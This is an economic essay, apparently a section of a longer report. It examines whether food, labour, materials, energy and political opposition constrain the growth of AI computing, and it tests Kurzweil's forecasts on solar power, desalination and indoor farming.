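If degradation reduced the world's harvests by 10%, farmers would first try to make up the loss with more fertiliser. Making ammonia, most of which becomes nitrogen fertiliser, takes about 2% of the world's final energy use. Producing a tenth more ammonia would take roughly 240 terawatt-hours of energy a year, equal to half the electricity data centres now use. Most of this energy would come from natural gas, which developers also want for power plants next to their data centres. In gas-importing countries, fertiliser makers and data centres could compete directly for gas.

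If fertiliser did not close the gap, food would become more expensive. People cut back very little on staple foods when prices rise, so even a moderate shortage raises prices sharply. If a 1% price rise reduced consumption by 0.1% and raised production by 0.1%, a 10% loss of production would raise crop prices by about 50%.

In rich countries, food prices would rise much less than farm prices. American farmers receive about 16 cents of each dollar spent on food, and the rest pays for processing, transport, shops and restaurants. A 50% rise in farm prices would therefore raise food prices by 8%. Americans spend about 11% of their income on food, so the increase would take about another 0.9% of their income. With the income elasticities used earlier, demand for AI would fall by 1.4% to 3%, and two to five weeks of progress in price-performance would make up for it. Poor families elsewhere buy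 more of their food as unprocessed grain, so they would pay much more of the increase, and some would go hungry.

Hunger can also bring down governments. Haiti's prime minister lost his job over food riots in 2008. Sri Lanka banned imports of synthetic fertiliser in 2021, and its rice harvest the following year was about a third smaller. Protesters drove out the president in July 2022, though the country had also run out of foreign currency to pay for fuel and medicine. But neither country had many data centres or any advanced chip factories.

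### A hundred million more farmers

World3 treats a food shortage as a claim on industrial output, but poor soil could also take workers. FAO's *Employment indicators 2000–2023 (July 2025 update)* (2025) counts 916 million people in farming, forestry and fishing in 2023, or 26.1% of all workers. If output per worker fell by a tenth, keeping total output constant would take

916 million / 0.9 ≈ 1,018 million workers,

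about 102 million more than now. That is many times the number of people in computing. The chip industry employs perhaps two to three million people worldwide. The average data centre in Virginia has about 50 employees, according to Axios, so the 4,000 or so in the United States would have around 200,000 if they were all that size.

The new farm workers would come from a non-farm workforce of about 2.6 billion and make up 3.9% of it. The comparison is alarming only if they come mainly from computing. If computing also lost 3.9% of its people and its output fell in proportion, progress at 40% a year would make up for the loss in about six weeks. In practice it would lose a smaller share, because chip engineers earn far more than farm workers and would be among the last to leave.

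The effect varies greatly by region. The table assumes that each region replaces its own lost output without trade:

| Region | Share of workers in farming | Extra farm workers if output per worker falls 10% (% of non-farm workers) | If it falls 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 46% | 9.5% | 85% |
| World | 26% | 3.9% | 35% |
| China | 23% | 3.3% | 30% |
| Europe | 5% | 0.6% | 5% |
| United States | under 2% | 0.2% | 2% |

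According to the UN study, over 90% of the specialised AI computing sold through the cloud is in the United States and China. The United States could easily replace lost farm labour. China is more exposed, because nearly a quarter of its workers still farm. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced processors and memory, employ few farmers but import much of their food, so a bad harvest abroad would raise their food prices.

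The example has two weaknesses, one that makes its estimate of the workers needed too low and one that makes it too high. Each extra worker on the same depleted fields would add less than the last, so labour alone would take far more than 102 million people. But farmers in most countries would buy fertiliser and machines instead, which takes fewer people. The trend of the past two decades suggests that machines have had the larger effect. Farming's share of the world's workers fell from 40% in 2000 to 26% in 2022, according to Vision IAS's *Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) Released ‘Statistical Yearbook 2024’* (2024). Harvests grew over the same period, so workers have been moving from farms to other sectors, the opposite of what Reitan feared.

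### Two food crises

World food prices rose by about 60% between 2006 and 2008, and global chip sales fell by about 3% in 2008 and 9% in 2009. The timing suggests that something other than food prices caused the drop in chip sales, so it does not clearly support Reitan. In the first half of 2008, when food prices were near their peak, chip sales were still higher than a year earlier. They fell sharply in the last months of the year, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed and food had started getting cheaper.

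The second shock followed the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2022, food cost on average about 45% more than in 2020. TSMC still raised its investment from $30 billion in 2021 to $36 billion in 2022, and its revenue grew by more than 40%. Sales of personal computers fell by about a sixth in 2022. Expensive food and fuel probably contributed, but many households had also just bought a computer during the pandemic. In 2023, total chip sales fell by 8%, while sales of AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold. Household budgets may affect laptop sales, but they had no visible effect on investment in AI.

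Neither crisis is a severe test, because the world never lost much food. The 2022 cereal harvest was only about 1% smaller than 2021's. Prices rose so much because of expensive fuel, war and export restrictions, and they fell again within a year or two.

### When would soil matter more?

Erosion is slow, but it can make sudden crop losses worse. Thinner soil holds less water, so the same drought destroys more of the crop. If several major grain regions failed in one year, the world's cereal stocks, about 30% of a year's use, could cover a moderate shortfall. But roughly half of those stocks are in China and may not be for sale.

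Export bans turn a shortage into a crisis for importers. India, Vietnam and other countries restricted rice exports in 2007 and 2008, and the world price roughly tripled within months. A rich chip-making country can outbid others for grain still on the market, but it can't buy grain if exporters stop selling. In a long blockade, Taiwan would have to put people and fuel into growing food, but its chip factories would probably already have stopped for lack of imported energy and materials.

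The most dangerous loss would be fertiliser. Roughly half of the world's people eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen, and much of the traded supply comes from a few gas-rich countries. About a third of internationally traded urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, comes from around the Persian Gulf, so the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 threatened harvests as well as power supplies. Farmers can use less fertiliser for a season and rely on nutrients left in good soil, but degraded soil has few left.

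If fertiliser supplies failed for several years and output per farm worker fell by half, the world would need over 900 million more farm workers (last column of the table). That is more than a third of the people who now work in other jobs. Few governments would then let data centres keep using natural gas that could be used to make ammonia for fertiliser.

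## Is computing losing labour and materials to other sectors, or taking them?

Reitan worried that shortages elsewhere would draw labour and materials away from computing. In 2025 and 2026, computing mostly drew them away from other sectors instead. Kauf reports that five technology companies now invest more, largely in data centres, than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas.

The comparison covers only one branch of energy, though. By the IEA's 2025 count, the world invests a little under $600 billion a year in oil and gas production, but about $3.3 trillion in energy of all kinds, including power stations, grids and solar panels. According to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), the largest US technology companies expect to invest over $800 billion in 2026, or about a quarter of the energy total.

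It is harder to say whether other sectors got less as a result. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of the country's output. An economy can supply that by producing more, importing more or spending less on something else. Imports covered much of it, mainly chips from Taiwan and South Korea. The companies investing in the hardware also paid largely out of their own profits, which might otherwise have gone to shareholders rather than into water pipes or oil wells. As these companies borrow more, they will compete for savings with homebuyers and city governments, and will be more likely to crowd out other investment.

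Some of the money for AI already comes from other companies' payrolls. Employers blamed AI for 208,000 announced layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts such announcements, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI did the work.

### Builders and electricians

Goldman Sachs economists estimate that construction employment exposed to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction as a whole. Their figure in June 2026 was 212,000, so the excess has since grown by about 18,000 jobs a month. It now equals nearly 4% of the roughly 8.3 million people employed in US construction. These jobs will last only as long as developers keep starting new data centres.

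The estimate doesn't show where the workers came from. Goldman measures the excess against the rest of construction, so the figure rises whether a data centre hires a school-leaver or hires an electrician away from a hospital site. The wider job market suggests that many recruits had no better offer. In November 2026, US payrolls fell by 6,000, while specialist contractors on nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs.

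Higher pay is better evidence that data centres attract workers from other sites. In late 2025 the recruitment company Skillit put average pay on data centre projects at about $82,000 a year, roughly a third more than on other construction projects. Some of the premium makes up for long hours and remote locations. Electricians are the most likely bottleneck because electrical work makes up around half the cost of building a data centre, and an apprenticeship takes four or five years.

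There is less evidence of delays to other construction. Andrew Anagnost, who runs the design-software company Autodesk, told Bloomberg in December 2025 that data centres were undoubtedly drawing resources from other projects, and that many public works would move more slowly than people wanted. His customers include many builders, so he is well placed to know, but his statement about public works was a forecast, and he gave no count of delayed projects. The effect on housing is even harder to judge, because high mortgage rates had slowed homebuilding before the AI boom, and a data centre needs few of the carpenters and roofers who build houses.

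### Memory, copper and turbines

Computing's share of demand varies greatly by material and is largest for memory chips. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory. If manufacturers move a tenth of their wafers to it, buyers of ordinary memory lose a tenth of their supply, and AI companies gain only about a third as many gigabytes as those buyers lose. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers a month, which analysts put at about 40% of world output. Two months later Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers and serve AI customers instead.

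Makers of phones and laptops had to pay much more for memory, fit less of it or raise their prices. Since phones and laptops are also computers, most of the diverted memory stayed within the computing sector, moving from small machines to large ones. Carmakers also need memory, but they buy relatively little.

AI data centres would take a small share of the world's copper. A Microsoft data centre near Chicago used 2,177 tonnes for 80 megawatts, or about 27 tonnes per megawatt. If AI power capacity grew 1.8-fold in a year from the 30 GW at the end of 2025, builders would add 24 GW. At that rate they would need about 650,000 tonnes of copper, or about 2.4% of the 27 to 28 million tonnes of refined copper the world uses each year. If a 1% rise in the price of copper makes other buyers use 0.2% less and mines produce 0.2% more, the extra demand would raise the price by about 6%. New power lines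 for the data centres would add to the demand.

Gas turbines and transformers matter more, because the rest of society needs the same equipment to relieve its own power shortage. Kauf counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects for US data centres, many of them only proposed. If turbines supplied all 47 GW, they would take more than two years of output from GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, which planned to produce about 20 GW a year from 2026. Kauf attributes the surge in turbine orders to both data centres and a general rise in electricity demand. A large gas plant in the United States now costs over $2,000 per kilowatt, about twice as much as a few years ago, and utilities recover that cost from all their customers.

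The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that US demand for large transformers would exceed supply by 30% in 2025. American homebuilders were already complaining in 2022 that they could not get smaller transformers for new housing, so data centres have worsened a shortage they did not start.

### A smelter becomes a data centre

Hawesville, Kentucky, is a real example of the earlier comparison between an aluminium smelter and an AI chip. Century Aluminum shut its smelter there in June 2022 because power had become too expensive, and about 600 people lost their jobs. In early 2026 it sold the site to TeraWulf, a data centre developer, for $200 million and a small stake in the new project. TeraWulf mainly wanted the site's 480-megawatt grid connection.

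At full capacity the smelter made about 250,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes around 400 megawatts. At $2,500 a tonne, that metal would sell for $625 million. By the lower estimate of $21 billion per gigawatt, AI computing on the same power could bring in $8.4 billion, about 13 times as much. The smelter had already been closed for more than three years, so the data centre ended the chance of a restart but did not cause the closure.

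### Do data centres raise household bills?

American households paid about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2020 and about 17 cents in 2025, a rise of roughly 30%. Consumer prices rose by about 25% over the same period, so most of the increase was general inflation. Utilities were also replacing old lines and protecting them against storms and wildfires.

A new data centre can raise or lower electricity bills. Suppose a utility sells 10 terawatt-hours a year and has fixed costs of $1 billion, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 2 terawatt-hours and the existing equipment can supply them, the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on new equipment, the fixed cost rises to 11.7 cents, and households pay part of the increase unless regulators charge the data centre separately.

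Both sides of the dispute have evidence. Kauf compares US states, European countries and Asian countries from 2019 to 2024 and finds that growing demand did not necessarily raise prices, because much depends on how fully customers use the grid. But in those years, before most of the AI boom, many grids had spare capacity. PJM, the grid operator that later failed to buy enough capacity, had little to spare. In its auction for the year from June 2025, the price of guaranteed capacity rose ninefold. The market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres, including some not yet built. Shared equally among the region's 67 million people, that would be about $140 each, though businesses pay some of it.

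Forecast increases are larger. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) cites research by four universities projecting that data centres will raise average US electricity costs by 6% to 29% by 2030, and by up to 57% in some states. Virginia and Texas face the largest increases. If utilities passed on the full national increase, a typical household bill of $145 a month would rise by $9 to $42.

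New York's governor now wants data centres to pay more for power or supply their own. That would protect households from the cost of a particular power plant, but data centres would still bid against utilities for turbines, gas and electricians, which can also raise bills.

### How many projects has opposition stopped?

A data centre developer can outbid a smelter for power and still lose a zoning vote. In the first quarter of 2026, developers dropped or local governments blocked at least 20 US projects after local campaigns, according to Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026). These projects represented over $41.7 billion of investment and at least 3.5 GW of power demand. The largest was Project Jarvis, a 1 GW site on old farmland in Florida. Its developers had promised to supply their own water and hide the buildings from the road. They lost a planning board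 vote in October 2025 and withdrew in February 2026, after the state's governor proposed AI regulation.

Later counts are much higher, but they measure different things:

| Who counted, and what | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap in May: cancelled | 20 projects, $41.7 billion | – | – |
| Heatmap in October: cancelled | $130 billion in the first two quarters together | (included at left) | $130 billion |
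| Data Center Watch: blocked or delayed | 75 projects, $130 billion | 45 projects, $68 billion | – |
| Relae: stopped | – | – | 16 projects, $64 billion |

The figures from Data Center Watch, a research group that follows the opposition, include projects that may still go ahead. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the group's count for the second quarter. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae, a climate company, counted 16 stopped projects, compared with seven a year earlier. Heatmap's October figure for the same quarter is twice as large in dollars. It comes from a new survey of public records and financial information, so subtracting the May figure from it would not give a reliable number for the second quarter. Heatmap thinks even its nine-month total of $260 billion is probably too low, because only about 60% of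 projects disclose their cost.

The projects cancelled in the first quarter came to about $12 billion per gigawatt. At that ratio, $260 billion would be about 22 GW, roughly the capacity of all US AI data centres at the end of 2025. The actual loss of computing must be much smaller, because developers often propose several sites for each one they mean to build, and some of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway for lack of power, tenants or money. Comparing the $260 billion with the $800 billion that technology companies are spending this year is also misleading, because the $260 billion would have been spent over several years.

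### Bans and pauses

By July 2026, legislators in 14 US states had proposed restrictions on new data centres, up from at least 11 earlier in the year. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. New York then became the first state to impose one on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year freeze on environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Over 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centres, were seeking grid connections in the state, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). In December a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

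Texas matters more to the industry. On 3 August its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered the state's utility regulator and grid operator to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection, and he halted approvals until they finish (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The order could delay about 300 large projects, but it doesn't cover many others (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). In September Abbott stopped environmental permits too. The grid operator expected its audit could last until December (Lee, 2026, *Abbott slaps halt on Texas data center permits*). The pause may continue after Abbott leaves office, since his elected successor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

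Most bans are local. The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback* (2026) reports a count of more than 500 towns, counties and other jurisdictions that had banned or restricted data centres by August, over 150 of them in July. Korolov cites a tracker that listed only 127 jurisdictions besides New York at about the same time, because it leaves out restrictions milder than a moratorium.

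In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against development. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that four Ohio towns banned sites above 25 megawatts and five others banned all data centres. Democrats also won both chambers of Congress, and some leading House Democrats want a national moratorium, according to Planetizen's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). President Trump has signed orders to speed up construction, so a moratorium would probably need enough votes to override his veto.

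Other countries restricted data centres earlier. Ireland largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin in about 2022, when data centres used nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. In December 2025 its regulator replaced that policy with a requirement that new sites provide their own generation or storage. The Netherlands halted very large sites for nine months in 2022 and then confined them to a few areas. Singapore paused approvals from 2019 to 2022, and developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. Officials there later began refusing some projects because of the water they would use.

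### Stopped, delayed or moved?

Of the 16 projects that Relae counted in the third quarter, local governments formally denied seven and zoning bans ended four. Developers withdrew the other five and could try again elsewhere. New York and Texas have so far only delayed projects. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) quotes a J.P. Morgan strategist who expects higher costs and more delays, but points out that attempts to slow construction before the election were either temporary or "struggled to advance".

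Singapore is the clearest case of projects moving. In the United States, 75% of the data centres under construction and 80% of those in planning are in mostly Republican states, according to CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026). Developers may be choosing these states for cheap land and quick permits as much as to avoid opposition. Republican states can also turn projects away, as Texas shows.

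Total data centre construction starts were still rising rapidly in the autumn of 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*. But a large data centre takes up to two years to build, so the sites that opponents blocked in 2026 would mostly have opened in 2027 or 2028. Any resulting slowdown in the growth of computing capacity would appear only then.

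### Can voters do what prices have not?

On the evidence so far, computing is taking labour and equipment from other sectors because it can pay more. Reitan worries about the reverse, that computing will lose labour and materials to other sectors, but this evidence doesn't contradict his claim that shortages would disturb the flow of resources.

One could still defend him by arguing that resource limits reach computing through public resistance. A power shortage raises bills, and voters then deny computing the resources that the market would have sold it. The evidence for this is good. Energy costs are the main reason for the opposition, by Korolov's account, and both Hochul and Abbott justified their orders by the need to protect power and water. Taiwan's drought also fits, because the government decided who got water, though it favoured the chip factories.

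But scarcity explains only part of the resistance. People also object to noise, the threat AI poses to their jobs, and tax breaks. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, puts the cost of the Texas tax exemption at nearly $3.3 billion and quotes an organiser who contrasts such tax breaks with the closure of rural schools. Project Jarvis failed even though its developers offered to supply their own water. If every data centre supplied its own power and used no water, the campaigns would lose their best argument, but many would continue.

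The mechanism also differs from the one Reitan expected, in which society would need the workers and materials for water, soil and energy. A zoning ban frees electricians and transformers, but they can then go to the highest bidder, which may be a data centre in another county.

Political restrictions would have to become much tighter to end exponential growth. If opponents blocked half of the expected increase in US AI power, so that it grew from 20 to 60 GW by 2030 instead of to 100 GW, power would still grow by 25% a year, and installed compute could grow about 1.75-fold annually. Under a complete national freeze, owners could still increase compute about 1.4-fold a year by putting new chips into existing buildings, while developers built more abroad. A ban on replacing chips would stop the growth in existing buildings, but the moratoria in New York and Texas apply to new projects.

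## Can computing ease the shortages of energy, water and food?

Computing could also escape the limits Reitan describes by helping to remove them. Kurzweil has argued for almost two decades that energy, water and food production are becoming information technologies and will therefore get exponentially cheaper, as computing does. If this happened fast enough, shortages would end before they drew many workers or much money away from computing.

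In an interview with Feeney (2011), Kurzweil said that solar panels would make energy cheap, that cheap energy would make it affordable to clean dirty and salty water, and that robots would grow crops in "computerized factories". Kurzweil (2014) adds in *The future of food, experts predict how our plates will change* that such vertical farms would free almost all the land now used for agriculture. The Georgia Straight's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts we’ll replace fossil fuels in 20 years* reports his view that shortages can even help, because limited resources sometimes create the pressure to change technologies.

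Feeney asked whether politics might get in the way. Kurzweil replied that two world wars and the Great Depression had not affected the growth of computing. That is some evidence against Reitan, but the Second World War diverted resources towards computing. The US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate the paths of shells, and Britain built Colossus to break German codes.

Kurzweil's expectations have changed little since. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) still predicts "enormous material abundance". According to a review quoted in the Capital Spectator's *Book Bits* (2024), the book predicts that solar power will dominate the world's energy supply during the 2030s. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that he expects vertical farming to make food prices plummet by the late 2020s.

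### The solar forecast

The forecast that solar would meet all energy needs within 20 years dates from at least February 2008, when Kurzweil presented it with a panel of American engineers. According to Live Science's *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say*, he called solar an information technology and said its use was doubling every two years, a thousandfold increase in 20 years. Kurzweil (2013), in *This is your future*, and an article in Fortune (2016) repeated the forecast with different starting points. The Fortune article also pointed out that his arithmetic would give solar 128% of the market.

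| Date of forecast | Starting point | Solar meets all energy needs by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | A thousandfold increase needed | 2028 |
| February 2011 | 0.5% of the world's energy | 2031 |
| December 2013 | Fewer than seven doublings left | 2030 |
| April 2016 | 2% of the market | 2028 |

Solar generated 2,778 TWh in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026*. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts that at 8.7% of the world's electricity. Total energy supply was just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 278 TWh), so solar provided about 1.7% of it, whereas the 2011 forecast implied 64%.

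The 1.7% figure understates how useful solar is. *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new energy* (Evans and Nam, 2026) explains that the statistics count all the energy in coal, oil and gas, although about two-thirds of it escapes as waste heat. Solar panels deliver electricity, and much less of that energy is lost. If the world gets about 200 exajoules of useful energy, solar provides up to 5% of it and would still have to grow 20-fold by 2031.

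Kurzweil was close on the growth rate. Solar would need a lot of luck to double every two years for 20 years, according to Econlib (2008), but from then until 2025 it doubled about every 2.2 years. His larger mistake was the starting point. Solar generated about 12 TWh in 2008, roughly 0.01% of the world's energy. A thousandfold increase from there would meet less than 10% of today's energy needs, or about a fifth by the more generous measure. The 0.5% he gave in 2011 was also far too high, since solar panels had produced only about 0.15% of the world's electricity the year before.

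Growth has slowed since those early years. Ember finds that solar generation grew by an average of 27% a year over the past decade, doubling about every three years. If that continued while electricity demand grew by 3% a year, solar would supply about 70% of electricity in 2035. But the world installed only 11% more solar capacity in 2025 than in 2024. If the generation added each year also grows by 11% annually, solar will supply about a third of electricity in 2035. That could make it the largest source of electricity, but electricity is only about 22% of the energy that consumers use.

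Kurzweil still deserves credit for expecting cheap solar power when, according to Fortune (2020), hardly anyone believed him. Solar met three-quarters of the growth in electricity demand in 2025. It also accounted for over 25% of the growth in all energy supply, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*.

### Cheaper panels and more panels

The forecast mixes up two trends. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is about how much a dollar buys, while the doubling every two years was in the amount of solar power people used. Subsidies can make use grow quickly even if panels hardly get cheaper. Use can also stall while panels get cheaper, for example because the grid can't take more power at midday.

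A learning curve connects the two. If X is the total capacity that manufacturers have ever produced and C the cost per watt, then

C = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−b),

where C₀ and X₀ are the starting values and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of production cuts the cost by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b).

In an article for The Economist, which Bownds (2024) reprints, Kurzweil writes that solar cells have become 99.7% cheaper per watt since 1975, while capacity has grown about two-million-fold. These figures give b ≈ 0.4, meaning that the cost per watt falls about 24% each time capacity doubles. Over those 49 years, capacity doubled every 2.3 years, but the cost took almost six years to halve. Kurzweil says the price-performance of computing doubles every 16 months, which is more than four times as fast as the cost of solar cells halved.

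On a learning curve, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The world has about 2,900 GW of solar panels. If it kept adding 647 GW a year, as in 2025, capacity would take four and a half years to double and another nine to double again. Costs would fall by about 6% a year during the first doubling and 3% during the second, compared with 9% when capacity doubles every three years. The curve also doesn't establish that production drives costs down, because panels sell better when they get cheaper.

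In the same article, Kurzweil expects AI to find materials that make solar energy almost free. He points to GNoME, a Google system that raised the number of known stable inorganic compounds from 20,000 to 421,000. But most of those compounds had only been predicted, and panels are no longer the main expense of a solar farm. In 2024, panels cost about 10 cents per watt on the world market and the average finished solar farm cost about 70 cents per watt, so free panels would make a farm only about a seventh cheaper.

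More efficient panels would help more, because a solar farm would need less land, steel and labour for the same output. Commercial panels convert about 23% of sunlight into electricity, and the theoretical maximum without concentrating the light is 68%, so better materials could at most triple the output. So far, panel prices have fallen mainly because of larger factories, thinner silicon wafers and fierce competition among Chinese manufacturers.

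Batteries fit Kurzweil's optimism better. Ember reports that their cost fell by 20% in 2024 and by another 45% in 2025. The batteries installed in 2025 can move 14% of that year's new solar generation from midday to other hours, and in Chile and Australia the figure is over 50%. Cheap storage makes solar far more useful to a data centre that runs all night. But the Energy Institute warns that grids and storage are not growing as fast as generation.

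### Fresh water from the sea

Most new desalination plants use reverse osmosis, in which pumps force seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt. The least energy this can take per cubic metre of fresh water is approximately

E = (π/r) × ln(1/(1 − r)),

where π is the osmotic pressure of seawater and r is the fraction of the seawater that becomes fresh. The pressure is about 27 bar, equivalent to 0.75 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. If half the seawater becomes fresh, the minimum is therefore about 1.04 kilowatt-hours. It rises with r because the remaining brine gets saltier and harder to squeeze.

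A good modern desalination plant uses about 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of fresh water, including pumping and cleaning the incoming seawater. The membrane stage alone used about 16 in the 1970s and uses about 2 today, which leaves little room for improvement. If whole plants improved by 40% a year, as chips do, they would reach the theoretical minimum in just over three years.

Large new desalination plants in Israel and the Gulf sell water for about 40 cents per cubic metre. Electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour accounts for 15 cents of that, so free energy would lower the price to about 25 cents. That remainder pays for membranes, buildings, staff and interest.

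Desalinated seawater is already cheap enough for households. A person who uses 150 litres a day would need about $22 worth a year. Israel gets most of its drinking water from the sea. Kurzweil was right that cheap energy can relieve a water shortage in a coastal city, and it could do the same for a chip factory.

Supplying farms with desalinated water is much harder. In a dry climate, growing a tonne of wheat takes about 1,000 cubic metres of water, which would cost $400, while the wheat usually sells for $200 to $250. Replacing all the fresh water that farms withdraw, about 2,800 cubic kilometres a year, would take about 8,400 TWh of electricity, three times the output of all the world's solar panels in 2025. Pumping the water inland would take more.

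### Growing food indoors

A vertical farm grows plants on stacked shelves under electric lamps. It can use over 90% less water than a field, needs almost no pesticide and produces the same crop all year. But it has to buy electricity to replace free sunlight.

In a 2021 industry survey, vertical farms reported using an average of 38.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of produce, compared with 5.4 for greenhouses. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, energy costs the vertical farms about $2.70 a kilogram. The most efficient lettuce farms use about 10 kilowatt-hours, which costs 70 cents. Some shoppers will pay that much extra for fresh salad, but salad is mostly water and contains few calories.

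Grain needs far more light, because it stores far more energy. The electricity needed per kilogram is

energy in the grain / (lamp efficiency × photosynthetic efficiency × share of the plant that is grain).

A kilogram of wheat contains about 4 kilowatt-hours of energy. Good lamps turn 80% of their electricity into light, wheat can store at most about a tenth of that light, and half the plant is grain. Growing a kilogram of wheat under lamps therefore takes at least 4 / (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity. That electricity costs $7, while a kilogram of wheat sells for less than 25 cents. Growing the world's three billion tonnes of cereals this way would take about 300,000 TWh a year, roughly ten times the electricity the world generates.

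Growing wheat indoors would not free much land either if the power came from solar panels. A hectare of panels generates about 1 gigawatt-hour a year, enough to grow 10 tonnes of wheat indoors, while a good European field yields about 8 tonnes per hectare. Panels have the advantage that they can stand in a desert where wheat would not grow. But Kurzweil's claim that vertical farms would free almost all farmland leaves out the land needed for the panels.

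Investors have lost a lot of money on vertical farming. AeroFarms filed for bankruptcy in June 2023, Bowery closed in November 2024, and Plenty, which had raised nearly $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Higher interest rates and power prices hurt all three, so their failures do not prove that indoor lettuce can never be profitable. But they mainly grew salad greens, the easiest crop to grow profitably indoors, so it now looks very unlikely that vertical farms will produce cheap food by the late 2020s.

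### What computers do for ordinary farms

Computing has helped more in open fields, though the measured gains are modest. The US Department of Agriculture estimated in 2016 that satellite-guided steering, yield maps and machines that vary the amount of seed or fertiliser each raised the profits of corn farms by 1% to 3%. Savings on a single input can be much larger. The manufacturer John Deere reported that its camera-guided sprayers, which spray only the weeds they recognise, cut herbicide use by an average of 59% in 2024. Using less herbicide saves money and reduces pollution, but produces little extra food.

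Computers also help breeders choose plants by their DNA before testing them in a field. Researchers from the seed company DuPont Pioneer reported in 2015 that corn hybrids chosen with such methods yielded 6.5% more than others in dry conditions and 1.9% more in good ones. US corn yields rise by about 1% a year, so the gain in dry conditions equals six or seven years of ordinary progress. In American dairy cattle, choosing breeding animals by DNA raised the yearly genetic improvement in milk yield by at least half.

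Better AI should find useful genes faster. But a breeder still has to grow the plants, test them over several seasons and produce enough seed, and a new wheat variety usually takes about ten years to develop. If two of those years went to work that doesn't require a growing plant, and a computer could do that work instantly, the variety would still take eight years.

### How much energy could AI save?

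The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories, buildings and power grids more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that consumers use worldwide. For example, when Google's AI company DeepMind let its software control the cooling of two commercial buildings, energy use for cooling fell by 9% in one and 13% in the other.

The potential saving of 13 exajoules is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. Most of the saving would be fuel rather than electricity, so the two are not quite comparable. But even if gas plants generated all the data centres' power, they would burn only about 2,100 TWh of gas. Evans and Nam report a higher estimate of data centres' use in 2025, 788 TWh against the IEA's 485. Raising the IEA's 2030 projection in proportion gives about 1,500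 TWh, still less than half the potential saving.

That comparison favours AI because it counts potential savings rather than forecast ones. The IEA's survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using AI. Companies also struggle with fragmented data and worry about privacy and cyberattacks, and much of their equipment has no digital connection. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes a widening gap between the rapid construction of data centres and the slow adoption of AI by the energy industry.

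The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. That would cancel at least a third of the potential saving, and possibly more than all of it. Total energy supply rose by 10 exajoules in 2025, so even the full saving would offset little more than a year of growth at that pace.

Most of the saving also does not depend on the data centres now under construction, because software that controls a cooling system needs very little computing power compared with a chatbot used by a billion people. A country could also have an AI boom without making these savings.

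Of the ways computing can ease shortages, better use of the grid may help computing itself the most. The IEA estimated in 2025 that sensors and software could free up to 175 GW of capacity on existing power lines worldwide. For example, an operator who measures wind and temperature can tell when a line is cool enough to carry more current. This could bring power to data centres years sooner than building new lines would, though it wouldn't replace missing power stations.

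### Why physical processes improve more slowly

Computers can represent a bit with ever fewer electrons, but a litre of water or a kilogram of wheat cannot get smaller. Producing either one takes a minimum amount of energy, which is often close to what people already use.

| Process | Today | Physical limit | Possible gain | Time to reach it at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional AI chips | H100 | Central estimate for CMOS | about 200-fold | 16 years |
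| Desalination, per cubic metre | 3 kWh | 1.04 kWh | 2.9-fold | 3 years |
| Solar panels, share of sunlight converted | 23% | 68% | 3-fold | 3 years |
| Ammonia for fertiliser, per tonne | 28 gigajoules in the best plants | about 19 gigajoules | 1.5-fold | 1 year |
| Lamps for indoor farms | 80% | 100% | 1.25-fold | 8 months |

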